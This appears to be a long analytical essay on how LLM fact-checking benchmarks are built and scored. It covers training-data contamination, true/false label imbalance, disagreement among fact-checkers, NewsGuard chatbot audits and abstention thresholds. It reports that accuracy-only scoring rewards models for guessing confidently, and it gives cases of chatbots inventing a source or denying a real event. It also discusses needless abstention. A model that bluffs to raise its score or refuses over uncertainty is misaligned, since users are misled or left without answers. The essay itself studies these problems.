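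| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.86% | 61.07% | 52.50% | 8.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.97% | 56.41% | 46.82% | 9.59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.30% | 57.48% | 47.16% | 10.31 |

The flags are only a rough guide to what a model knows. On 180 claims labelled by people, the two measures of meaning agreed with the human labels 76% and 82% of the time, but the researchers had used those same claims to choose the threshold. GPT-4o-mini, with a training cutoff of October 2023, had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is almost two years later. If the flags mainly reflected memories of recent events, GPT-5.2 should have had more.

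It is also uncertain how much of the difference in scores comes from stored knowledge. He and colleagues drew both groups from the same sources and months, and found them similar in topic and style. But claims about well-documented facts are easier both to remember and to look up. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Gemini 3.0 Pro switched to a new angle less often when searching for flagged claims, which could be because they remembered the facts or because the facts were easier to find.

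The rankings also changed. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims but came fourth on unflagged claims, where GPT-5.2 led. This change has limited importance because the top three models on unflagged claims were within 0.4 points of one another and each model had its own set of flagged claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash still had the highest accuracy on unflagged claims.

He and colleagues therefore also compared the models on 154 claims that stayed below every threshold for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1, at 55.93%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.64%. Always answering "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time. Only 19 of the claims were supported, so this ranking is also fragile.

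### Contamination or skill?

Many of the flagged claims concern old facts. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. Another, from November 2025, was that Ronald Reagan signed a 1986 law requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. The claim about Barron Trump's 2028 Senate run was new, but a model could reject it using the minimum age for senators.

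He and colleagues count all of these as contamination because they want to measure how well a system finds evidence, and a model that already has the evidence can skip that step. The label seems wrong for a test of judgment, since a fair judge may use anything known when the claim was made. Reagan's law had been on record for 39 years by then, so a model that uses it is not relying on hindsight.

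The walrus claim still doesn't belong in a test of claims that nobody can yet refute or confirm, since news reports had settled it three years earlier. The Barron Trump claim does belong, because a good fact-checker would notice the age limit. Excluding every claim that older facts help to assess would make the test harder than real fact-checking. It would be better to keep these claims and report their scores separately, because a model that handles them well may still fail when older facts don't help.

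Similar articles cannot show whether a model deduced its answer or remembered a fact-check of a similar claim. An evaluator could test this by changing the claim so that the deduction gives a different result, for instance by making the candidate 35. A model that reasons from the age limit should then stop objecting.

Guo and colleagues took a more direct approach when they tested GPT-4o-mini on persuasive false claims. They asked the model for the date and details of 20 events and excluded the 12 it had information about. The model still classified 122 of the 240 false claims about the other eight events as ones it could judge from general knowledge. The share it had no basis for judging was as low as 17% for the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, which has long been a subject of conspiracy theories. So a model can have good reason to doubt a claim about an event even when it has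 no information about the event itself.

### Why before-and-after comparisons disagree

If models rely on memorised outcomes, they should do worse on claims made after their cutoff. Studies disagree about whether they do. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's score rose from 72.57% to 80.45%.

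The scores measure different things. RealFactBench's text calls its figure accuracy, but its results table gives it as macro-F1. Saju and colleagues do report accuracy. A change in the mix of true and false claims can push the two measures in opposite directions. Imagine a model that always recognises 60% of true claims and 85% of false ones:

| | Half the claims are true | 6% of the claims are true |
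|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| F1 on true claims | 69% | 30% |
| F1 on false claims | 76% | 91% |
| Macro-F1 | 72% | 61% |

The model's ability is the same in both columns. Its accuracy rises because it is better at recognising false claims and is now tested on more of them. Its F1 on true claims falls because false claims now make up most of those it labels true.

These proportions come from *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*. Fontana and colleagues (2025) used equal numbers of true and false claims for 2013 to 2023, but they could find only 30 true claims for their set of 500 from 2024. The Llama 3 and Mixtral models they tested had a lower F1 on true claims from 2024 and a higher F1 on false ones. The table shows the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of training cutoffs.

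The mix of true and false labels could also explain much of the rise that Saju and colleagues found. Their claims up to 2020 come largely from an older dataset, and the later ones from ClaimReview, a shared format for published fact-checks. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview entries yield a claim that is acceptable as it stands. Saju and colleagues also counted partly false claims as false, which favours a model that tends to say "false".

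GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43% of their claims, and the accuracy figures cover only the rest. In a later test on claims from August 2024 to February 2025, it answered only 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its cutoff. It was right on 83.5% of the claims it answered, or about 39% of all 1,970.

Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added newer information after the official cutoff. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, offered a similar explanation when they saw no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This explanation cannot account for the later test, which used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, before any of the claims were made.

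The fall in RealFactBench is harder to attribute to label mix. Yang and colleagues also report that the correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the correct ones fell from 0.405 on older claims to −0.022 on newer ones. A model that could still distinguish true claims from false ones should have a positive correlation whatever the mix, so GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the newer claims. Its rate of "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%.

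The cutoff may not be the only cause. The earlier group contains claims from before 2024, and the later group contains claims from 2025. Yang and colleagues used this split for all seven models, despite their different cutoffs. The benchmark also mixes general knowledge, such as the most common human eye colour, with rumours and news events. GPT-4o's correlation on news events was about zero across the whole benchmark, so a larger share of claims about news events in the later group could have produced much of the fall.

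VeriTaS offers a better comparison because half the claims in every quarter are true and half are false. Models rate each claim from −1 to 1, and the error is the average squared distance from the correct rating. Without web search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 after it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Rothermel and colleagues saw the same pattern on claims without images or video. The models have different cutoffs and each got worse after its own, which is difficult to explain by newer claims being harder.

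The balance is partly artificial, because language models wrote most of the true claims by correcting false ones. The result still makes it likely that memory inflates scores on old claims. Search can supply some of the missing knowledge. On claims from early 2026, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error from 0.453 to 0.183 but did not reduce GPT-4o's.

### When the stated cutoff is wrong

All these comparisons depend on knowing when a model's training data end. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 and uses a statistical method to find the event dates at which a model's scores drop abruptly.

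OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B has a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped in September 2023. The model's own answer when asked was September 2021, so asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for testing it. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. Its average was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025.

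At least a dozen models from nine companies had a drop in the same month as the earlier one. Pęzik and colleagues' suggestion that the earlier drop could mark the end of a first phase of training therefore seems doubtful. A change in the questions, or in the amount of news text available online, would more easily explain why the drops happened together.

A model's stated cutoff can be too late or too early. If the training data contains little from the months before the cutoff, it may lack the outcomes of some claims in the "before" group, and the comparison then understates the effect of memory. If the training data includes events after the cutoff, it may contain the outcomes of some claims in the "after" group. GPT-3.5 may be an example of the second case. Its stated cutoff is September 2021, but its scores dropped a second time in April 2022, which suggests that its training data included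 some information from the months between.

Claims also stop being new as developers release models with later cutoffs. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models with reported cutoffs as late as 16 February 2026. All 901 claims from late 2025 fall within the training period of a model that recent. The study used facts that had changed after 16 February, such as drug labels and sports records. It also excluded any change announced before 1 February, because a model can learn about a future event from its announcement.

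## Which claims and labels the benchmarks contain

A test can produce a misleading score even if it excludes every leaked page and every memorised outcome. Most tests of fact-checking are *retrospective benchmarks*, built from claims whose verdicts were already known. Test-builders get most of these claims from fact-checkers, who choose claims they already suspect. Many test-builders then drop the claims that nobody has settled. They label the rest with the verdicts that fact-checkers reached after further research, sometimes using evidence that nobody had when the claim was made.

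### Fact-checkers choose claims they doubt

Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2021. PolitiFact increasingly selected false claims after 2016, and fewer than 10% of the claims it selected in 2021 were correct, even counting "mostly true" as correct. That figure describes the claims PolitiFact chose to check, not everything that public figures and Facebook users said. Fact-checkers have limited time, and few readers need confirmation of something they never doubted. FactCheck.org, another American organisation, typically stops checking a claim once it appears to be true (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*).

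Fact-checkers other than PolitiFact also rate few claims true. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) analysed 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that 8% were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024, so newer benchmarks may contain an even smaller share of true claims than older ones. The one outlier was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7% of its claims true.

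Wack and Warren also looked at what ordinary users doubt. People on X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. In a sample from January and February 2026, Grok rated 19,042 posts as either true or false, and 51.4% of them as true. These ratings are not established facts, and some users were only mocking the poster. But in a smaller sample, the verdicts of a search-based model from Perplexity matched 84% of Grok's "true" ratings and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts on which the Perplexity model could not reach a verdict. The share of true claims that an AI fact-checker faces on a social network is therefore probably much closer to half than to 8%.

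Benchmarks reflect which claims fact-checkers prefer to check, and these are often false. In Lu and Setiawan's masking test on AVeriTeC, 1,735 of the 2,554 claims (68%) were false. The share was also 68% in He and colleagues' filtered set of 154 claims from late 2025, and 94.5% in the part of QuanTemp++ that Lu and Setiawan used for validation. By contrast, 70% of the PHEME threads that resolved were about true rumours.

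### One model, four scores

With names hidden, Qwen3-14B recognised 13.1% of the true claims in the masking test and 93.7% of the false ones. If a share $p$ of the claims in a test is true, a model with these recall rates has an accuracy of

$$A(p)=0.131\,p+0.937\,(1-p).$$

The table shows this formula's results for four mixes of claims, and also the results using the model's recall rates with names visible (42.1% and 84.6%).

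| Source of the mix | Share true | Accuracy, names hidden | Accuracy, names visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checks | 8% | 87% | 81% |
| AVeriTeC masking test | 32% | 68% | 71% |
| Posts that users asked Grok about | 51% | 52% | 63% |
| Resolved PHEME threads | 70% | 37% | 55% |

With names hidden, the model's accuracy falls from 68% on the AVeriTeC mix to 37% on the PHEME mix, although its ability has not changed. On the fact-checkers' mix, it scores higher with the names hidden than with them visible. Hiding the names makes the model call almost everything false, which raises accuracy when fewer than about 24% of the claims are true. In that case, a developer who relied on accuracy would choose the version that can barely tell true claims from false ones.

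The calculation assumes that recall rates are the same across sets of claims, but they may differ. True claims that reach a fact-checker tend to be surprising, such as the claim that a town cancelled its fireworks because of a walrus, and a model might recognise ordinary true claims more often. It might also do worse on breaking news than on claims from 2020 that its training data covers. The 37% shows how much the mix of claims can matter, but it is not a forecast of how Qwen3-14B would do on rumours.

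The tendency to say "false" also appears outside AVeriTeC. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) tested a language model on claims generated from large data tables. Slightly more than half of the claims were true, but the model called 89% of all the claims false and recognised only 12.7% of the true ones. The paper's error counts imply an accuracy of about 49%, no better than chance.

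### What balanced metrics fix

The simplest remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall on true claims and recall on false claims. Qwen3-14B scores 53% with names hidden and 63% with names visible, and these scores stay the same for any mix of true and false claims as long as the two recall rates don't change. A program that always answers "false" scores 50%.

He et al. use macro-F1 as their main measure because their labels are so unbalanced. Macro-F1 also penalises one-sided answers. On the masking test, always answering "refuted" gives 67.9% accuracy but only 40.5% macro-F1. However, macro-F1 still changes with the mix of labels.

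Neither measure helps much when a test has too few true claims. The filtered set has only 19, so one answer changes recall on true claims by about five percentage points. He and colleagues suggest rebalancing future benchmarks by adding corrected versions of false claims, as VeriTaS does, but these may not resemble the true claims that people doubt.

A balanced score also does not show how far a user can trust a particular verdict, because that depends on what share of the claims the user encounters are true. When Qwen3-14B is given the names, its "false" verdicts are right 76% of the time on AVeriTeC's mix of claims. If 70% of the claims were true, those verdicts would be right only 39% of the time.

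### The claims that nobody settled

No metric can correct for claims missing from the test. In PHEME, 103 of the 330 threads were about rumours that stayed unverified. A program could judge all the other threads correctly but confidently call each of those 103 true or false. It would score 100% on a test that drops unverified rumours and 69% on one that keeps them with "not enough evidence" as the right answer.

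He and colleagues do keep such claims, which make up 30 of their 154. That share probably understates how common they are, because fact-checkers have already passed over many of them. Wack and Warren cite research that lists available evidence among the conditions for checking a claim, so a rumour with little evidence either way is less likely to be checked.

Wack and Warren's headline figure also leaves out the unclear cases. Of the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, and it gave a mixed answer or declined on the other 22%.

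### Labels from a later date

On 9 April 2021, Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the same claim "False" and noted Snopes's earlier rating. If a model read the evidence available on 9 April and answered "not enough evidence", its answer would match Snopes's label but not PolitiFact's. Anyone who builds a test using only the later verdict will penalise the model for not knowing what fact-checkers found out afterwards.

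Test-builders also have to convert fact-checkers' ratings into a few labels, and they do so in different ways. *DeClarE* (2018) counts PolitiFact's "half true" as true, *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts it as false, and Glockner and colleagues group it with "mostly false" as mixed. So the same archive can produce quite different proportions of true and false claims. Under either of the first two schemes, a model that correctly explains which part of a claim is true could be marked wrong.

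### How often fact-checkers disagree

Published verdicts rarely contradict one another outright. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to find 749 Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 that PolitiFact had also checked. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6%). Lee and colleagues read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

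| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has a finer rating scale | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Timing ("Unproven" at Snopes, "False" at PolitiFact) | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction was over whom the politician Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a column about voter fraud.

This is reassuring about the fact-checkers but less so about benchmarks, which use the rating without the reasoning behind it. Even after Lee and colleagues merged "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false", 193 of the 749 pairs (26%) still had different labels. Some of those pairs were not really the same claim. For the others, a model's answer could be marked correct or incorrect depending on which organisation's rating the test-builder used.

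*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* also found almost complete agreement, this time between PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* on whether statements by Donald Trump were false. But much of this agreement came from how the statements were selected. The *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, and Markowitz and colleagues mainly compared it with statements PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse.

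Agreement is much lower when fact-checkers rate claims they did not choose. Wack and Warren describe a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts that users had asked chatbots about. The professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time. Agreement may be lower here because organisations mostly publish verdicts on claims they can settle, whereas hired raters also get unclear ones. According to Lee and colleagues, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) similarly found that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

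The 57.9% does not mean that Grok-3 was wrong about the other 42% of posts. Suppose there were only two possible verdicts and each professional was right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two professionals would then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 59.3% when $q$ is about 72%. Even a perfect model would agree with a single professional only 72% of the time. (More than two verdicts, or shared mistakes, would change the number.)

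Averaging ratings from several people can reduce this noise. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, while 1,128 Americans rated only the headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But averaging would not help if all the raters relied on the same later evidence.

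It is less clear how often fact-checkers reverse a verdict. PolitiFact's withdrawal of its rating of Li-Meng Yan's claim is well documented, but there seems to be no published count of such reversals. The closest figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who found timing differences in 13 matched claims (1.7%). In those cases one organisation reached a verdict and the other did not, so they are weak evidence of how often fact-checkers later withdraw a firm verdict.

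Rating standards may also drift without any formal reversal. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) pointed out that assigning a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one, and that editors' judgment may shift gradually. Benchmark developers could at least record the date of each verdict and check for later changes.

### NewsGuard's chatbot audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims currently spreading. Each round of its *AI False Claims Monitor* uses ten claims that NewsGuard considers provably false. Analysts ask each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. This gives 30 answers per chatbot per round.

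NewsGuard labels an answer a "debunk" if it refutes the claim and "misinformation" if it repeats the claim, even if it also urges caution. An answer such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" is a "non-response". The combined failure rate counts both misinformation and non-responses.

The audits have an advantage over retrospective benchmarks because NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that anyone who repeats a test weeks later will probably get different answers, partly because chatbots begin to cite new debunks. But none of the claims are true, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" to the news of Nicolás Maduro's capture, and answers of that kind score well in these audits.

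NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures. It argues that developers increasingly want their chatbots to give accurate information about the news and should not settle for "an incomplete product" that avoids the problem. This is reasonable when a refutation is easy to find, since a user who gets no answer may go on believing the claim. NewsGuard also sells testing services to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them, so it has a commercial interest in making refutation the goal, though that does not make its argument wrong.

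The best-known result depends heavily on the scoring rule. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, so the combined rate of falsehoods and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%. Overall, the chatbots got worse if a falsehood is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a non-response, and improved if it is less than that.

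Chatbots that gained web search stopped declining to answer and began to rely on unreliable pages, which NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls a "structural tradeoff". Answering more often would alone have produced more falsehoods, but the answers also became less reliable. When the chatbots answered, they repeated the tested falsehood 26% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later.

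Other months make the doubling look less certain. The table adds the first round, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and NewsGuard's reports for December 2024, June 2025 and July 2025.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 62% |
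| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

Non-responses fell fairly steadily, so that change is probably real. The rate of repeated falsehoods went up and down, and it was lowest in August 2024 among these six months. Measured from July 2024 instead, the increase would have been only five points. Each round has just ten claims, so one or two convincing claims can change the result considerably.

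The scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Euronews (2025) listed August 2025 rates from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, or 3 and 17 answers out of 30. NewsGuard's announcement gives a version number only for ChatGPT-5, so most of the scores are hard to link to particular models.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May, but its public summary of that round gives no failure rate.

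The newest figures come from an experiment that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The experiment used neutral and leading questions but no requests to produce misinformation, so the result is not directly comparable with the January result.

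NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened accurately, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that did only some of these things "muddled" and counted them as failures. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, but this objection is weak for some of those answers. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

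Caution is easier to defend when good evidence has not yet appeared. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* for June 2025, Talbot and Olson (2025) acknowledge that reliable information that month was "often scarce or delayed". One claim NewsGuard tested was that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au ran the story. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

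NewsGuard refuted the claim by checking the flights' histories on the tracking website Flightradar24, whose spokesman confirmed by email that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace. The airline, Cargolux, also published a denial. Talbot and Olson note that a chatbot could not have emailed Flightradar24. It might, however, have found the denial or the flight histories. On the first day, a chatbot may have had only a screenshot and some posts to go on, so "I cannot confirm this" could have been the most accurate answer, but NewsGuard would still have scored it as a failure.

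## Declining to give a verdict

*Abstaining* means declining to call a claim true or false. A chatbot would have abstained if it had answered "I cannot confirm this" when asked about the Chinese cargo plane. Different ways of abstaining suit different situations.

"The evidence is insufficient" is a claim about the evidence, so it can be wrong. It is the right answer when the model has searched properly and a well-informed person would still be in doubt, as with the origin of the COVID-19 virus. It would have been a mistake on the morning after Nicolás Maduro's capture, when every major news outlet had confirmed the event.

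A chatbot that had not searched could honestly have answered "I do not know" that morning, but that answer describes only the model's own knowledge, so the user would not have learned whether anyone else knew.

A refusal to discuss a claim gives no information about the claim or the model's knowledge. Some claims may be harmful to discuss, but uncertainty is not a reason to refuse, since the model can say it is uncertain.

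Finally, a model can delay its verdict to search or wait. A search takes seconds, so it should nearly always come before the other responses. Waiting makes sense when something will soon settle the claim and the user doesn't need an answer sooner. For example, a fact-checker asked about Prince's rumoured secret show could have told fans that they would know by the end of the night.

Graders often treat different ways of declining to answer as the same. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that gives caveats or a partial answer. The grading prompt in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates replies that call a question unanswerable for lack of information from other abstentions. This distinction matters for new claims because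 a model that wrongly says nobody knows misinforms the user, unlike one that says "I do not know".

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect a score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

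if it answers. This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer if its confidence exceeds $t$ and abstain otherwise.

At $t=0.75$ an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% confident expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points from answering, and one that is 70% confident expects $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$. (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the same formula but misprint this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.)

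For a claim that must be either true or false, a threshold of 0.75 means the model should abstain whenever it assigns the claim a 25% to 75% chance of being true. A threshold of 0.5 would almost never make it abstain, because one of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

In the simple model of the PHEME rumours, a new rumour has a 70% chance of being true, so a fact-checker using $t=0.75$ should abstain. It should still abstain after five hours, when the chance is 35%. After ten hours the chance is 11%, and answering "false" has an expected score of 0.56.

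Those figures, like the rule itself, depend on someone eventually settling the claim. A test can include claims that never resolve by accepting "the evidence is insufficient" as a correct answer worth 1 point. That answer carries the same risk as any other verdict, so a model should give it only if it is more than $t$ confident that the evidence is insufficient. "I do not know" still scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues use the rule to explain why language models guess when they are unsure. Ordinary accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. This is the case $t=0$, where any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever its search fails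 to produce a confident answer.

Their remedy is to state the threshold and the penalty in the question, to make clear when the model should guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 4,326 short factual questions with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions did not state the threshold and penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer comparing accuracy scores would have rejected it. It improved every model's score at every penalty once they were stated.

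This shows that the scoring rule can change which system looks better. It is weaker evidence that accuracy scores made models bluff, though this is plausible because developers choose between models partly on such scores.

### Coverage and selective error

A model that abstains needs two numbers to describe its performance. *Coverage* is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, and *selective error* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. With coverage $C$ and selective error $e$, the average score under the threshold rule is

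$$C\left(1-\frac{e}{1-t}\right).$$

At $t=0.75$ the score is positive only if fewer than 25% of the verdicts are wrong. A model that always abstains scores exactly 0.

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) asked GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo to judge 47 news stories, all written by GPT-4o and all containing false claims.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
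| Stories judged | 45 | 37 |
| Coverage | 96% | 79% |
| Wrong verdicts | 9 | 8 |
| Selective error | 20% | 22% |
| Average score at $t=0.75$ | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo "prioritizes minimizing errors". It abstained five times as often as GPT-4o, but its verdicts were no more reliable, so it seems to have abstained on the wrong stories. The sample is too small to rank the two models, but the comparison shows why the number of abstentions alone is weak evidence of good judgment.

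Selective error alone can also mislead, because a model can keep it low by answering only the easiest claims. A fair comparison holds coverage equal across models or uses a score that combines coverage and selective error.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

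Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined whether a rise in abstention means that a model is applying the rule. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At $t=0.75$, telling the models to reply "with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

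Without the instruction, a higher threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. One version gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one, which cannot be right if its confidence stayed the same. When Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, they still barely used the threshold.

An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Moon then corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose corrected estimate exceeded $t$.

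| Threshold | Coverage with "I abstain" offered | Of those, correct | Coverage with outside threshold | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold clearly did better at 0.5, where the models had been abstaining on many questions worth answering. At 0.75 the two methods scored about the same.

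The correction is hard to apply to new claims, though, because Moon fitted it with the answers to the test questions, and nobody has those answers for an unsettled claim. A fact-checker would have to fit it on older claims and hope it also works on new ones. Moon took two sets of trivia questions, fitted the correction on each, and applied it to the other. In one direction, the method was too cautious but still worked well at $t=0.5$. In the other, it answered 29% of the questions at $t=0.75$ and scored worse than always abstaining.

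Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can be trained to follow a stated threshold across a range of benchmarks and model sizes. Moon's attempts were less successful. A model trained on two thresholds answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, when it should have answered fewer at the higher threshold. Training on four thresholds fixed the order, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question made the model answer nearly everything again.

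Moon's results cover small models and trivia, and the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold. In both cases, an evaluator should probably vary the threshold and check that the model's decisions change with it.

### Grading against the evidence of the day

To test abstention on news, evaluators need to know what the evidence supported at each moment. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 737 news events of November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, split almost equally among real, fake and ambiguous. Models judge each claim with evidence cut off three days before the event made headlines, on the day itself, or three days after.

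Every claim has two answer keys, one for the final truth, which never changes, and one for the verdict a human expert could reach from the evidence up to the cut-off. Under the second key, a claim that later proved true can count as ambiguous at first, so a model can be right to withhold a verdict on it. Most benchmarks don't test for this.

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
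| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day itself | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

At the earliest cut-off, always answering "ambiguous" would be right on 3,698 of the 4,392 claims, or 84.2%. No model scored higher. The best of the 18 in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.81%. A supplementary test lists 83.08% for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but the same row of results also appears under another model's name. In a second round, with claims from December 2025, always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 83.7%, and the best model scored 82.76%.

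A model could therefore achieve high accuracy at this cut-off by reading carefully or by answering "ambiguous" by default. Xu and colleagues also report macro-F1, and the later cut-offs provide another check, because a model that defaults to "ambiguous" should do badly once the evidence has arrived. All the scores below use the evidence-based key.

| | Accuracy, three days before | Macro-F1, three days before | Accuracy, three days after | Macro-F1, three days after |
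|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 30.5% | 33.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7% | 60.3% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.7% | 54.5% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23.7% | 33.5% | 69.4% | 63.9% |

GPT-5.2 passes both checks. Its early macro-F1 is twice the score from always answering "ambiguous", and it still does well three days after the event. Qwen3-235B-A22B performs best with the later evidence but gives verdicts too early, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct does this much more often.

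Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears almost as cautious as GPT-5.2 at first, but it is right only half the time once the evidence is available. Its early macro-F1 is high partly because cautious models still score better on this measure when so few claims are decidable. Only 694 claims are labelled real or fake at that stage, so a model that wrongly gives a verdict on even a tenth of the other 3,698 loses a lot of precision on those two labels.

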